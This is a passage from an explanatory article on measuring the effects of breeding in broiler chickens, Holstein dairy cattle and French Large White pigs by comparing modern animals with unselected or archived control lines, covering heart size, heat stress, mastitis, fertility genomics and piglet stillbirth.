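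Even if a modern bird's heart is a smaller share of its body only because the bird is larger, breeding is still responsible, because it made the bird so large so early. The remedy depends on whether the curve relating heart size to body weight has changed. If it has stayed the same, slower growth or a lower slaughter weight would restore the old proportions. If it has fallen, as Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests, a modern bird would have a small heart even at the old weight, and breeders would have to select for larger hearts.

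### Comparing birds by age, weight or maturity

Birds of equal weight can be at very different stages of growth. To estimate how far along they were, the Alberta researchers fitted an S-shaped growth curve, the Gompertz curve:

W = A × exp(−exp(−k(t − T)))

W is weight at age t, A is adult weight, k is the rate of maturing and T is the age of fastest growth. The estimated adult weights were 2.4 kilograms for the 1957 strain, 3.6 for the 1978 strain and 7.1 for the 2005 broiler. At 905 grams, a 1957 bird had reached 38% of its adult weight, but a 2005 bird had reached 13%. The 2005 bird reached 39% at 42 days old, when it weighed about 2,780 grams.

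The next table uses the heart to show how much the choice matters. It applies the Alberta coefficients for males to the strains' average weights, assuming that the eviscerated carcass is two thirds of live weight.

| Matched by | 1957 bird | 2005 bird | Heart as a share of the carcass, 1957 | Heart as a share of the carcass, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 days, 586 g | 42 days, 2,780 g | 0.65% | 0.52% |
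| Weight | 56 days, 905 g | about 22 days, 905 g | 0.57% | 0.68% |
| Maturity | 56 days, 905 g | 42 days, 2,780 g | 0.57% | 0.52% |

As a share of body weight, the modern strain's heart is a fifth smaller than the unselected strain's at equal age, a fifth larger at equal weight and about a tenth smaller at equal maturity. The difference at equal weight may be due to chance, since the two strains' heart curves did not differ significantly, but the three comparisons would give different results from one another even if the curves were identical.

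Comparing birds of the same age shows how today's farmed birds differ from those of 1957, which is what a farmer or vet would want to know. The difference includes every effect of size, and it can depend on the age chosen. *Distinct genes and pathways associated with transcriptome differences in early cardiac development* found that the heart's share of body weight was over 1.5 times as large in Ross broilers as in Illinois birds at 6 days, but smaller by 21 days.

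Comparing birds at the same weight shows whether breeding has changed how a body of that size is built. At equal weight, the bird from the unselected strain is older and closer to adulthood. Young, a geneticist at B+LNZ Genetics in New Zealand, notes that an animal with a larger adult size is leaner and less mature than a smaller type at the same weight. Organs such as the heart grow early, so the larger type should have the heavier heart at equal weight. Wall and Anthony's result fits this. Schmidt and colleagues found a lighter heart in the modern bird, although its larger adult size would lead one to expect a heavier one, so their result is more worrying than a 20% difference would otherwise be.

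Comparing strains at equal maturity shows whether breeding did more than increase adult size. Training material from MLA, the Australian livestock industry body, describes an experiment in which large and small strains of Merino sheep had the same proportions at maturity despite different weights. If broilers had changed only in adult size, old and modern birds should also have the same proportions at equal maturity.

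Modern broilers mature faster than older strains, despite being larger. According to MLA, the time an animal takes to mature rises with its adult weight to the power 0.27, so tripling adult weight should make growth take about a third longer. The Alberta researchers instead estimated that the rate of maturing rose by almost half between 1957 and 2005. Flores Granados also found that the two modern crosses matured faster, at 0.047 to 0.048 a day compared with 0.032 in the heritage line. The modern crosses had estimated adult weights of 7.0 to 7.8 kilograms, compared with 3.7 for the heritage line.

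These estimates are extrapolated from young birds, so a lower adult weight with faster maturing can fit the data almost as well as a higher one with slower maturing. *Evaluation of the potential growth and body composition of the Cobb 700 genotype* (2024) reported much higher adult weights than the same protocol had given 28 years earlier, but no change in the rate of maturing. The faster maturing may date from before the mid-1990s, or the methods may give inconsistent results.

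The Auburn experiment kept the heritage birds until 63 days, a week longer than the modern ones, so they would reach at least 2 kilograms. At similar maturity, the heritage birds had proportionally more fat and minerals. Their shin bones were heavier and wider for their weight but had lower mechanical strength. This complicates the common idea that breeding simply left modern broilers with legs too thin for their bodies.

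Reddish and Lilburn (2004), in *A comparison of growth and development patterns in diverse genotypes of broilers*, tried to avoid the size problem by choosing commercial lines that grew at similar rates relative to their eight-week weight but had different carcass traits. This helps separate selection for breast muscle from selection for weight, but it can't replace a comparison with an old strain because all the lines are modern.

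### Four populations in the heat

The University of Arkansas keeps a longer series, with jungle fowl, the Athens-Canadian strain of the 1950s and its own random-bred populations from 1995 and 2015. *Effects of Cyclic Chronic Heat Stress on the Expression of Nutrient Transporters* (Abdelli, Ramser and colleagues, 2021) describes how the university made the last two. The 1995 population combines seven male and six female parent lines. For the 2015 population, the university blended four commercial crosses from three breeding companies over five generations of random mating.

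Brugaletta, Greene and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cyclic Heat Stress on Feeding-Related Hypothalamic Neuropeptides*, report an experiment that used the series to study heat tolerance. The researchers raised 150 males of each population in climate-controlled chambers. From 29 days, half the chambers rose to 36°C for eight or nine hours a day while the rest stayed at about 25°C. These were the weights at 56 days:

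| | Normal temperature | Daily heat | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle fowl | 0.88 kg | 0.86 kg | 2% |
| 1950s | 0.97 kg | 0.94 kg | 3% |
| 1995 | 3.19 kg | 2.95 kg | 8% |
| 2015 | 5.01 kg | 4.46 kg | 11% |

Only the 1995 and 2015 birds lost a significant amount of weight. They also ate about 9% less in the heat, while the feed conversion ratio did not change significantly in any population. Sensitivity to heat therefore appeared between the 1950s and 1995. It may have increased since, but the difference between 8% and 11% is weak evidence for that because there were only three pens of each population at each temperature.

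A shorter heat exposure divided the populations in the same way. Tabler, Greene and colleagues (2020), in *Intestinal Barrier Integrity in Heat-Stressed Modern Broilers*, heated birds from the four populations to 36°C for two hours. Body temperature rose by 0.5 to 1°C in the 1995 and 2015 birds but not in the others. In those two populations, more of a fluorescent marker also passed from the gut into the blood, which suggests that heat had made their intestines leakier.

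Both experiments matched the birds by age, so size may explain much of the result. Birds lose heat through their surface, and a bird five times as heavy as another of the same shape has about 40% less surface per kilogram. Breeding would still be the cause, but the remedy might be to slaughter birds at a lower weight in hot weather. Researchers could test this by heating modern birds when they weigh one kilogram, though these would be about a month younger than 1950s birds of that weight.

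### What a wild ancestor can stand in for

The difference between a jungle fowl and a modern broiler includes the effects of domestication thousands of years ago, centuries of breeding for eggs and other traits, and the last seventy years of commercial selection. To separate the effects of commercial selection from the rest, researchers need an intermediate strain.

Schmidt and colleagues compared their birds with published figures for red jungle fowl, which weighed about 300 grams at 35 days. The Illinois birds were about 3.5 times as heavy, and the Ross birds were 1.7 times as heavy as the Illinois birds. On these figures, most of the proportional gain in weight came before the 1950s. Breast muscle, however, made up about 9% of the body in both the jungle fowl and the Illinois birds and 18% in the Ross birds, so commercial selection accounts for the whole increase in its share.

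How much of the growth falls before and after 1957 depends heavily on which intermediate strain is used. Alberta's 1957 birds weighed about 450 grams at 35 days, and its 2005 broilers weighed about 2,080 grams. With those birds in place of Schmidt's, weight increased by a factor of only 1.5 before 1957 and 4.6 afterwards. The jungle fowl figures also come from a separate experiment, so differences in husbandry could account for part of the earlier gain.

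Jungle fowl also vary in size, so they don't provide a single baseline. At 56 days, the Arkansas jungle fowl weighed almost as much as the 1950s broilers. Baxter, Dridi and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Intestinal Permeability and Liver Bacterial Translocation*, identify the jungle fowl in another Arkansas experiment as Giant Jungle Fowl, the kind that Wall and Anthony raised to 1.8 kilograms. If the heat experiments used the same stock, their baseline was an unusually large bird, and its similarity in weight to the broilers would be weak evidence that thousands of years of domestication hardly affected growth.

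Baxter and colleagues also found that the ranking of wild and modern birds can reverse within days. They measured how much of the fluorescent marker leaked through the gut in birds on a corn diet. At 10 days, the modern broilers had 1,163 nanograms of the marker per millilitre of blood serum and the jungle fowl had 40. At 20 days, the modern birds had 8.5 and the jungle fowl had 127. They suggest that a jungle fowl's gut takes longer to mature, which could explain the jungle fowl's higher leakage at 20 days but not their much lower leakage at 10.

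The heat experiments included both jungle fowl and 1950s birds. Neither population lost a significant amount of weight or became hotter during the two-hour exposure, so there is no sign that domestication had reduced heat tolerance before commercial selection began. Researchers could not have ruled out this effect by comparing only jungle fowl and modern broilers.

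## The Minnesota dairy herd with an unselected line since 1964

The University of Minnesota has managed two lines of Holstein dairy cows together since they separated in 1964, whereas most of the chicken strains had lived apart for decades before researchers raised them together. Both Holstein lines went through the same changes in feed and housing, so researchers could watch a harm develop in one and check whether it also appeared in the other.

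*Health Care Requirements of Dairy Cattle. I. Response to Milk Yield Selection* (Hansen, Young and colleagues, 1979) describes how the experiment began. The university paired 66 Holstein females by sire and split them into two matching groups. It bred one group and its descendants to the bulls whose daughters were predicted to give the most milk, and the other, the control line, to bulls that were average in 1964.

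Jones, Hansen and Chester-Jones (1994) report in *Response of Health Care to Selection for Milk Yield of Dairy Cattle* that the selected line was bred each year to the four bulls ranked highest for milk among those artificial insemination companies offered. The bulls were chosen for no other trait, so the early studies measure the effects of selecting for milk alone. Many later studies compare the control line with modern Holsteins more generally, whose breeders also considered other traits.

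### What stored semen keeps constant

Charles Young, who founded the herd, chose 20 bulls for the control line. When their semen ran low, the university collected more from their sons (Achen, 2018, *What 1960's Holstein genetics look like today*). In 2018, a federal repository in Fort Collins, Colorado, held enough semen from the 1960s to breed the herd for more than 100 years.

Freezing stops genetic change in the bulls but not in the cows. Suppose the cows have come to differ from the 1964 bulls by an amount d in some trait, and natural selection among the cows shifts the average of those that become mothers by a further c in each generation. Calves get half their genes from a 1964 bull, so their difference from the bulls is:

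d′ = (d + c) / 2

If this continues, d settles at c. In a chicken flock that breeds its own males, the same selection could add up to 10c in ten generations. Using the bulls' sons weakens the correction, because a son carries only half of his father's genes.

Stored semen also can't undo chance differences between the 20 bulls and the rest of the breed. The longer the university uses these bulls, the more closely the line resembles them rather than the average Holstein of 1964. Holsteins had already undergone selection by then, because the US Department of Agriculture had been ranking dairy cattle for milk and fat since 1936.

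Inbreeding in the unselected line has stayed low. Kim, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Artificial Selection on Runs of Homozygosity in U.S. Holstein Cattle*, used pedigrees to calculate average inbreeding of 1.6% in a group of control cows and founding bulls, compared with 4.3% in the selected line and 4.5% in commercial Holsteins. By the drift formula used for the chicken flocks, inbreeding of 1.6% corresponds to typical drift of about 0.2 additive standard deviations in a trait. The actual drift may be somewhat larger, because the university avoids mating relatives, which delays inbreeding more than it delays drift.

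### What the extra milk cost in health care

Over the first nine years, Hansen and colleagues observed 130 selected and 163 control cows. The selected cows gave more milk, but each cost $27.00 a year more in labour and other expenses. They needed more labour for udder, leg and digestive problems, and more spending on udder and respiratory treatment and on insemination. Some of the insemination spending may not reflect poor health, because semen from top bulls can cost more.

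Jones and colleagues followed cows born from 1975 to 1990, 236 in the selected line and 227 in the control line. Health care for a selected cow cost $28.22 more than for a control cow in the first lactation, and $49.44 more per lactation when later lactations were included. Most of the difference came from mastitis, an inflammation of the udder usually caused by bacteria. The dollar figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because prices rose between them and the 1979 total covers more than health.

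The gap in mastitis costs was present early on and did not widen over those 16 years, although the selected line's milk yield kept rising. It should have widened if mastitis costs simply rose in step with milk. The selected cows' costs did rise faster than the control cows' for reproduction, digestion and ketosis, a disorder in which a cow short of energy breaks down too much body fat.

Most of the spending came in the first 20 days after calving. Jones and colleagues found little difference between the lines in heifers that had not yet calved or in cows between lactations. This suggests that the selected cows had trouble with the demands of producing milk rather than being frail in general.

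Treatment costs are an imperfect measure of disease because they also depend on how readily staff treat a cow. The control cows are smaller and fatter, so staff could probably tell the lines apart and may have been quicker to treat a cow that gave more milk.

Selection was profitable for the farmer. Hansen and colleagues found that the selected cows' extra income, after feed, more than covered their extra health care and semen. In a national model covering 1970 to 2020, summarised in NIMSS's *S1096* (2024), selection accounted for a gain of $843 per cow a year, and better management and nutrition for $666. Changes in fertility and larger body size reduced the gain. But profit calculations count mastitis only as treatment costs and lost milk, so they leave out the cow's pain.

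### Fertility in the two lines

Ma and colleagues report that the average US Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive than in 1964. The selected line in Minnesota followed both national trends, while milk yield and fertility did not change in the unselected control line.

In the terms used for the broiler experiments, *h*, the effect of new husbandry on animals with old genes, was close to zero for fertility. Four decades of changes in husbandry either did not harm the control cows' fertility or did harm that other improvements offset. The selected line's decline is *b* + *i*, the effect of new genes under modern husbandry. The experiment can't separate *b* from *i* because the university did not keep selected cows under the husbandry of 1964.

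The health-cost studies are consistent with a slow decline. Hansen and colleagues found no difference between the lines in labour or expense for reproduction, but Jones and colleagues later found the selected cows' reproductive costs rising faster. A change of 30 days over 40 years averages less than a day a year, so a study of the first nine years could easily have missed it.

### Comparing the genomes

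Ma and colleagues looked for the genetic changes behind these trends. They compared three groups of Holsteins:

- 317 cattle representing the breed before 1964, including 228 control cows, ten of the founding bulls and 63 of their sons
- 215 bulls born between 1975 and 1985, after about 20 years of selection
- 1,654 modern cows, after about 40 years of selection

The researchers used 45,878 markers, places in the DNA where cattle commonly carry one of two variants. For each marker, they calculated the difference between the groups in how common one variant was.

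Marker frequencies can differ between groups by chance, so researchers set a threshold by comparing the 149 modern cows kept at the University of Minnesota with the other modern cows, which had been bred towards the same goals. Almost no marker differed in frequency by more than ten percentage points, so they treated larger differences as probable effects of selection. Between the first and last groups, 40.7% of markers differed by at least that much. The figure was 34.6% over the first 20 years and 10.4% over the second.

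This threshold doesn't account for drift in the control line. The modern cows in Minnesota and elsewhere descend largely from the same bulls, so comparing them shows how much two samples of one population differ. It can't show how far two populations drift apart over 40 years. If a variant starts at frequency p and inbreeding reaches F, drift typically changes its frequency by:

√(p(1 − p)F)

A variant that starts at 50% typically drifts by about 6 percentage points at the control group's inbreeding of 1.6%, and about one in nine such variants would pass the ten-point threshold. At modern Holsteins' inbreeding of 4.5%, the same variant typically drifts by 11 points. Drift in both populations would make about 40% of variants that started at 50% differ between them by ten points or more without any selection, along with about 18% of those that started at 10%. These figures are rough because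 the pedigrees are incomplete and some of the inbreeding may date from before 1964.

Ma and colleagues also checked the direction of change, which is a better test. Of the 18,693 markers over the threshold, 18,229 moved the same way in both 20-year periods. Only the first comparison uses the control group, so if its drift had produced most of the differences, many markers should have reversed direction in the second period. Very few did, so drift in the control line can't be the main explanation.

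A variant's frequency can move consistently even if selection didn't favour that variant, though. Many modern Holsteins trace back to two bulls, Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation. Selection for milk made these bulls popular, but much of the rest of what they carried was there by chance. As the descendants of such bulls multiplied, any variant the bulls carried could keep becoming more common, whether or not it affected milk. The 40% figure is therefore the share of the genome that differs between the groups, not the share that affects milk.

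The Agricultural Research Service's *Breeding and Genetic Change in the Holstein Genome* had put the affected share at up to 30% in 2009. In it, geneticist Curt Van Tassell said changes as large as the team had found were almost certainly the result of selection. This is more convincing for the largest differences than for those just over the threshold. One variant in *ADGRG2*, a gene that other researchers have linked to male infertility, had a frequency of 99% in the control group and 39% in a sample of 294,079 recent cows, a difference that drift would rarely produce.

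### Whether fertility genes explain the decline

Ma and colleagues narrowed the search by averaging the differences over long stretches of chromosome and identifying 234 regions that stood out from the rest of the genome. Averaging removes some random variation, but neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so they drift together.

They found that 125 of these regions contain or lie near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many fertility genes would lie in or near 234 regions picked at random. It could be large, because fertility depends on a great many genes. *ADGRG2* isn't among the 198, because it lies about a million DNA letters from the nearest selected region.

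They then used national records to estimate each marker's effect on milk yield and on daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of how quickly a bull's daughters conceive. A negative correlation between the two effects means variants that raise milk yield tend to lower fertility. The main analysis left out a region around *DGAT1*, a gene with an unusually large effect on milk.

| Markers | Correlation without the *DGAT1* region | Correlation with it |
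|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| All 234 selected regions | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| 125 regions with fertility genes | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| 109 regions without known fertility genes | −0.21 | −0.09 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that harmful variants of fertility genes hitchhiked with selection for milk, based on the difference between correlations of −0.30 and −0.21. But the correlation was −0.27 in both the selected regions as a whole and the entire genome, only slightly weaker than the −0.30 in regions with fertility genes. That small difference could easily be due to chance, even if every marker counted as independent evidence. With the *DGAT1* region included, the correlation in regions with fertility genes was weaker than in the genome as a whole.

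The correlation across the whole genome is better evidence of a genetic conflict between milk and fertility than the list of genes. This correlation could result from either pleiotropy or hitchhiking. To show that a particular gene contributed to the decline, researchers would need to find the variant responsible and show that cows carrying it conceive less easily than otherwise similar cows.

The herd comparison shows that the decline was genetic, whichever genes were involved. The genome study is more useful for finding a remedy, because breeders could separate variants that merely lie close together on the genome. In an encouraging exception, 160 modern cows in that study, all daughters of one bull, combined high milk yield with high pregnancy rates, few calving problems and low cell counts in their milk, a sign of healthy udders.

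### Infecting the udder

The same study found 67 immune genes in or near the selected regions, and less genetic variety in the block of immune genes where Ma and colleagues had proposed hitchhiking. Lippolis, Putz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Holstein genotype on immune response to an intramammary Escherichia coli*, tested whether the cows' defences had changed. They put about 430 live *E. coli* bacteria into one udder quarter of each of five control cows and seven modern ones, all in their first lactation.

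The modern cows had more bacteria in their milk than the control cows from six hours to two and a half days after infection. They also ran a higher fever, and more of a blood protein leaked into their milk. The numbers of two kinds of white cell fell in their blood but not in the control cows' blood. The infection stayed largely within the udder in the control cows, while the modern cows' response spread through the body.

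This is more direct evidence than the antibody tests in chickens, because the researchers followed a real infection. But five cows can't represent the whole control line well, particularly if some were closely related. The researchers also put the bacteria past the end of the teat, which normally helps keep them out. The experiment therefore tests how well a cow fights an infection but not how often she gets one, and the number of mastitis cases on a farm depends on both.

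Several other studies exposed the animals, or their blood, to bacteria or parts of bacteria. In the pilot study *Effect of bovine genotype on innate immune response of heifers*, Cousillas-Boam, Weber and colleagues (2019) injected four heifers from each line with lipopolysaccharide, part of the outer wall of bacteria such as *E. coli*. The modern heifers produced more of the inflammatory signal TNF-α, and the control heifers produced more of another, interleukin-6. In a later experiment by the same group, the control line produced more of both.

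In *Effect of Holstein genotype on ex-vivo cytokine response to lipopolysaccharide (LPS)* (2022), Brink, Weber and colleagues sampled blood from ten control and eleven modern cows, from two weeks before calving to seven weeks after, and mixed bacterial components into the samples. Blood from the control cows released more interleukin-6 and interleukin-1β. The University of Minnesota's *Unique herd of U of M Holsteins can help reduce mastitis* (2023) reports that in follow-up work, the lines differed less clearly when the components came from Gram-positive bacteria, a group that also causes mastitis but doesn't include *E. coli*.

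In the infected udders, however, the modern cows had more of these two signals in their milk. Both results can fit a stronger immune system in the control line, because a fast response to a fixed dose could clear the bacteria early and leave fewer to respond to later. But if researchers can read either more or less of a signal as a sign of better immunity, the signal alone is weak evidence. The bacterial counts are easier to interpret.

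Two studies measured gene activity in blood cells 24 hours after exposure to live bacteria. Sarlo Davila, Boggiatto and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of selection genotype on immune response to Brucella abortus RB51*, used cells from four cows from each line. The activity of 412 genes differed between the lines, and many immune genes were more active in the control cows. Kaplan, Sarlo Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Host- and genotype-specific transcriptomic responses to Mycoplasma bovis infection in bison*, used cells from seven cows from each line and exposed them to *Mycoplasma bovis*, which causes pneumonia and mastitis. Exposure changed the activity of 4,871 genes in the control cows' cells and 3,904 in the modern cows' cells. The gene for interferon gamma, a signal that helps the body destroy infected cells, became more active in the control cells but not in the modern cells.

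A response that changes the activity of more genes isn't necessarily better. Bison cells changed the activity of the fewest genes, 2,714, but switched on the most inflammatory signals, and *Mycoplasma bovis* often kills bison. Kaplan and colleagues didn't infect any live animals, so they can't say whether the control cows would have been less ill.

### Higher cell counts in the grazing herd

A larger comparison, at the university's organic and low-input grazing herd in Morris, Minnesota, seems to show the opposite. In *Dairy Wellness Traits from genomic testing with a control Holstein cow population*, Heins, Pereira and colleagues compared 45 control cows with 64 modern Holsteins that first calved between 2011 and 2017. They also used a commercial DNA test to predict each cow's health and profitability. A higher disease score means a healthier cow.

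| | Control cows | Modern cows |
|---|---|---|
| Milk in first lactation | 4,114 kg | 6,563 kg |
| Somatic cell score | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Predicted resistance to mastitis | 108 | 102 |
| Predicted resistance to lameness | 106 | 101 |
| Predicted resistance to ketosis | 101 | 102 |
| Predicted value of health traits | $235 | $103 |
| Predicted overall profit | −$745 | $402 |

The somatic cell score measures the number of body cells in milk, mostly white blood cells, which increase when the udder is inflamed. Each extra point means twice as many cells. On the usual scale, the control cows' score of 3.2 is about 115,000 cells per millilitre, roughly 1.6 times the 71,000 or so for the modern cows' score of 2.5. By this measure, the modern cows had healthier udders.

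Dilution could explain nearly all of the difference. The modern cows gave 1.6 times as much milk, so if both lines shed the same number of cells, the control cows' milk would contain 1.6 times as many per millilitre. Breeders may also have improved udder health in modern cows since Jones and colleagues did their study. In the *E. coli* experiment, cell counts did not differ between the lines after the first day, even though bacterial counts did, so the cell score may be a poor guide to how well these cows fight infection.

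The DNA test predicted less mastitis and lameness in the control line, but this isn't enough reason to dismiss the cell scores. Such tests estimate the effects of markers from the records of recent cows, and they may be less accurate for cows whose genes come from the 1960s. Counting cases of mastitis in the two lines at Morris would be more informative than either measure.

The modern cows' advantage in milk also seems to depend on husbandry. At Morris, they gave about 2,450 kilograms more than the control line. Cousillas-Boam and colleagues give typical yields of 6,200 kilograms for the control line and 11,100 for modern Holsteins, a difference of 4,900. The Morris figures cover only first lactations, when cows give less milk, so grazing explains only part of why the gap was smaller there.

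### Two lines on two diets in Scotland

Researchers test breeding and feeding together in the Langhill lines, a Holstein herd at the Crichton research farm in south-west Scotland. They breed a select line to bulls with the highest genetic merit for milk fat and protein, and a control line to bulls of average merit. When the cows first calve, researchers randomly assign those from each line to one of two diets, according to *Identification of Immune Traits Correlated with Dairy Cow Health, Reproduction and Productivity* (Banos, Wall and colleagues, 2013). One diet is rich in concentrates, as on intensive farms, and the other is mostly forage.

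The select cows had more health problems than the control cows, and cows on the concentrate-rich diet had more than those on forage. The herd included all four combinations of line and diet, so the researchers could also calculate the interaction, as in the broiler experiments. Banos and colleagues report only the separate effects, so it isn't clear whether the richer diet did more harm to the select cows than to the control cows.

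Researchers choose four or five new bulls for each line of the Scottish herd every year, according to *Association of plasma microRNA expression with age, genetic background and functional traits*. The control line therefore improves with the national average and is not an archived strain. Comparing the two lines shows how the best current bulls differ from average ones, which is useful to a farmer choosing semen today. Any harm that had spread equally through both lines would not show up in that comparison, but it could show up in the Minnesota herd.

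Banos and colleagues also took repeated blood samples from 248 of the Scottish cows. Several immune measures differed consistently between cows and were associated with mastitis, lameness or fertility, but not with lower productivity. If those differences are heritable, breeders might be able to improve health without losing much milk production.

### The herd today

Control-line cows live at Morris and in Ames, Iowa, where the US Department of Agriculture's National Animal Disease Center keeps a small herd with the university for infection studies, as *Progress and persistence of diseases of high consequence to livestock* describes. Kaplan and colleagues took their blood samples in Ames. If the university lost the cows, it could rebuild much of the line from the semen stored in Colorado.

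Brian Crooker of the University of Minnesota still leads research on the herd, and his publications include a 2025 paper on how breeding and energy balance affect the fats in early-lactation milk. Leslie Hansen, who worked on both health-cost studies, was due to retire at the end of 2024. Crooker's team is looking for the genetic variants that make *E. coli* infections milder in the control line, so that breeders can select for them in modern cows.

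## Frozen semen as the archive: French pigs of 1977 and 1998

The Minnesota herd uses stored semen to keep a line of cows genetically close to the cows of 1964. French researchers measured the effects of 21 years of selection in pigs without keeping an old herd. In 1999, INRA, the national agricultural research institute, inseminated some modern Large White sows with thawed semen from 17 boars born in 1977 and others with fresh semen from 23 boars born in 1998.

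The sows produced 30 litters by the 1977 boars (the old group) and 33 by the 1998 boars (the modern group). In each group, the researchers picked 15 males and about 80 females at random and mated them only within their group. They studied the females as mothers over up to six litters and raised about 1,000 of the next generation in each group to slaughter weight. Both groups lived under the same husbandry.

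### Why the difference has to be doubled

A boar supplies only half of his offspring's genes. Let A₇₇ and A₉₈ be the average genetic merit of the two sets of boars for some trait, and S the average merit of the sows. The expected averages of the two groups are:

old group = (A₇₇ + S) / 2
modern group = (A₉₈ + S) / 2

Subtracting one from the other removes S and leaves a difference, D, of (A₉₈ − A₇₇) / 2. Random mating within a group doesn't change its expected average, so the next generation also differs by D. The geneticist C. Smith proposed the resulting estimate in 1977:

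genetic change = 2D
genetic change per year = 2D / 21

Doubling D multiplies its variance by four and its standard error by two. Because the estimate and its error both double, the result's statistical significance doesn't change. But researchers with a pure 1977 herd could measure the whole change directly, with half the standard error. Researchers using frozen semen would need about four times as many pigs to match that precision.

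Litter size shows how the calculation works. Silalahi, Setiadi and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of selection on the efficiency and variability of sow reproduction*, report averages of 11.59 piglets per litter for old-group sows and 12.83 for modern ones, counting stillborn piglets. D is therefore 1.24, with a standard error of 0.48:

genetic change = 2 × 1.24 = 2.48 piglets
standard error = 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 piglets
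change per year = 2.48 / 21 = 0.12 piglets, with a standard error of 0.05

Even with 535 litters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 extra piglets.

### Leaner pigs that grew somewhat faster

French breeders first selected for growth, feed efficiency and lean carcasses. Tribout, Caritez and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of genetic trends in French Large White pigs*, estimated the yearly gains, which add up as follows (± gives the standard error):

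| | Change per year | Change over 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| Daily weight gain | +3.7 ± 1.3 g | +78 ± 27 g |
| Feed conversion ratio | −0.014 ± 0.005 | −0.29 ± 0.11 |
| Backfat on the carcass | −0.35 ± 0.07 mm | −7.4 ± 1.5 mm |
| Muscle in the carcass | +0.41 ± 0.08 points | +8.6 ± 1.7 points |

Growth increased by about 9% of the pigs' average, far less than in broilers. Leanness changed much more than growth did. Selection did not measurably affect back length, leg length or back width, and a small rise in feed intake could be due to chance.

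An earlier report on the same experiment, *Estimation, par utilisation de semence congelée, du progrès génétique réalisé en France* (Tribout, Caritez and colleagues, 2004), covers 58 traits. At the usual 5% level, about three of them would seem to have changed even if none had, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0022. The changes in backfat and muscle content had p-values well below that threshold.

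Most of the changes in meat quality did not meet the stricter threshold. The meat became slightly more acidic in all five muscles tested, with pH falling by 0.10 to 0.16, but none of these falls met the threshold. The researchers still suspected a general decline in meat quality, because most of the measures changed for the worse. The amount of fat within the loin muscle, which affects eating quality, did not change.

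Several of the harms found in sows and piglets would also miss that threshold. The evidence for them is more convincing where different measurements agree than where it rests on one p-value just below 0.05.

### More piglets, and more of them stillborn

Breeders began to select strongly for litter size at the end of the 1980s. Silalahi, Tribout and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of the effects of selection on French Large White reproductive performance*, measured the effects from ovulation to birth. Over 21 years, the number of eggs a sow released rose by about 4.6. Losses before birth reduced the gain to 2.5 piglets born, and losses during birth reduced it to 1.9 born alive.

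To find out why, researchers watched the next generation of sows give birth, or farrow. *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 1998 for farrowing characteristics* (Canario, Rydhmer and colleagues, 2007) compared 68 old-group litters with 69 modern ones. Modern litters had 0.7 ± 0.3 more stillborn piglets, and the increase appeared in both first and second litters. First litters did not differ significantly in size between the groups, so larger litters can't be the whole explanation.

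Farrowing did not take significantly longer in modern sows, and the intervals between piglets were similar. But stillborn modern piglets had longer umbilical cords, 34 centimetres compared with 25, according to the French version of the study, *Evolutions génétiques entre 1977 et 1998 des caractéristiques des porcelets* (2007). Fewer of their cords still contained blood, which suggests that more cords ruptured or failed before birth and cut off the piglet's oxygen. Knots in the cord were also more common in modern piglets, but there were only ten cases in total. Piglets in both groups were equally likely to be born wrapped in membranes.

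The French version gives the probability of stillbirth as 5.4% in the old group and 10.2% in the modern one, but describes the modern risk as four times as high. The discrepancy may come from doubling the genetic difference between the groups. The modern group's odds of stillbirth are 1.99 times the old group's. Because genetic effects multiply the odds, doubling the difference squares that ratio, giving 3.96.

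The modern group had modern parents on both sides, so its 10.2% is the rate for a fully modern pig. The estimate for a pure 1977 pig depends on the scale used. Doubling the difference in percentage points gives only 0.6%, which is hard to believe, while doubling the difference in log odds gives 2.8%.

The increase was smaller in the experiment's larger set of litters. Silalahi, Setiadi and colleagues found 1.18 stillborn piglets per old-group litter and 1.52 per modern litter, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). In *Estimation of the effects of selection on French Large White sow and piglet performance*, Silalahi, Tribout and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,796 old-group piglets and 3,529 modern ones, and found that a modern piglet was 40% more likely to be stillborn and 28% more likely to die on its first day. If 40% is the effect of half the genetic change, the whole change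 would roughly double the risk of stillbirth, which is a more reliable figure than the fourfold increase from 137 litters.

### Heavier newborns with smaller reserves

Modern piglets were heavier at birth, which counts against low birth weight as an explanation for their deaths. In the 2017 analysis, the estimated genetic change was +240 ± 72 grams after adjustment for litter size.

The heavier modern piglets had less stored energy. *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 1998 of body composition* (Canario, Père and colleagues, 2007) analysed the bodies of 18 old-group and 19 modern newborns. The modern piglets' carcasses contained less protein and energy. For their birth weight, their livers were lighter and held less glycogen, the stored sugar that helps a piglet keep warm until it drinks its first milk. In blood samples from 165 piglets, the modern group had lower levels of glucose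 and of IGF-1, a hormone involved in growth. The groups did not differ in the activity of a liver enzyme that releases glucose or in the concentration of protein in the loin muscle. The researchers concluded that selection had left piglets less mature at birth.

*Estimation, par utilisation de semence congelée, des effets de la sélection* (Canario, Tribout and colleagues, 2005), a preliminary analysis of groups of 12 and 9 carcasses, also found less carcass protein, lighter livers, less glycogen and lower blood glucose. But it found less muscle protein and no change in IGF-1, and the later analysis found the reverse on both. The evidence for smaller reserves is therefore stronger than the evidence on muscle or hormones.

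Small reserves are more dangerous if a piglet is slow to suckle. Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer (2014), in *Genetic trends in maternal and neonatal behaviors*, found that modern newborns moved less while staff weighed them. Modern piglets took an average of 86 minutes to start suckling, compared with 69 for old-group piglets, but the researchers could time only 24 litters and the difference was not significant. In second litters, 7% of modern piglets had trouble breathing, compared with 3% of old-group piglets, but there was no such difference in first litters.

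### The piglet's genes or its mother's

Modern piglets in this experiment differ from old-group piglets in their own genes and in their mothers' genes, which affect the womb, the milk and how the mother behaves. Geneticists call the effect of an animal's own genes direct and the effect of its mother's genes maternal. Either effect could make modern piglets die more often, and simply comparing litters can't separate the two.

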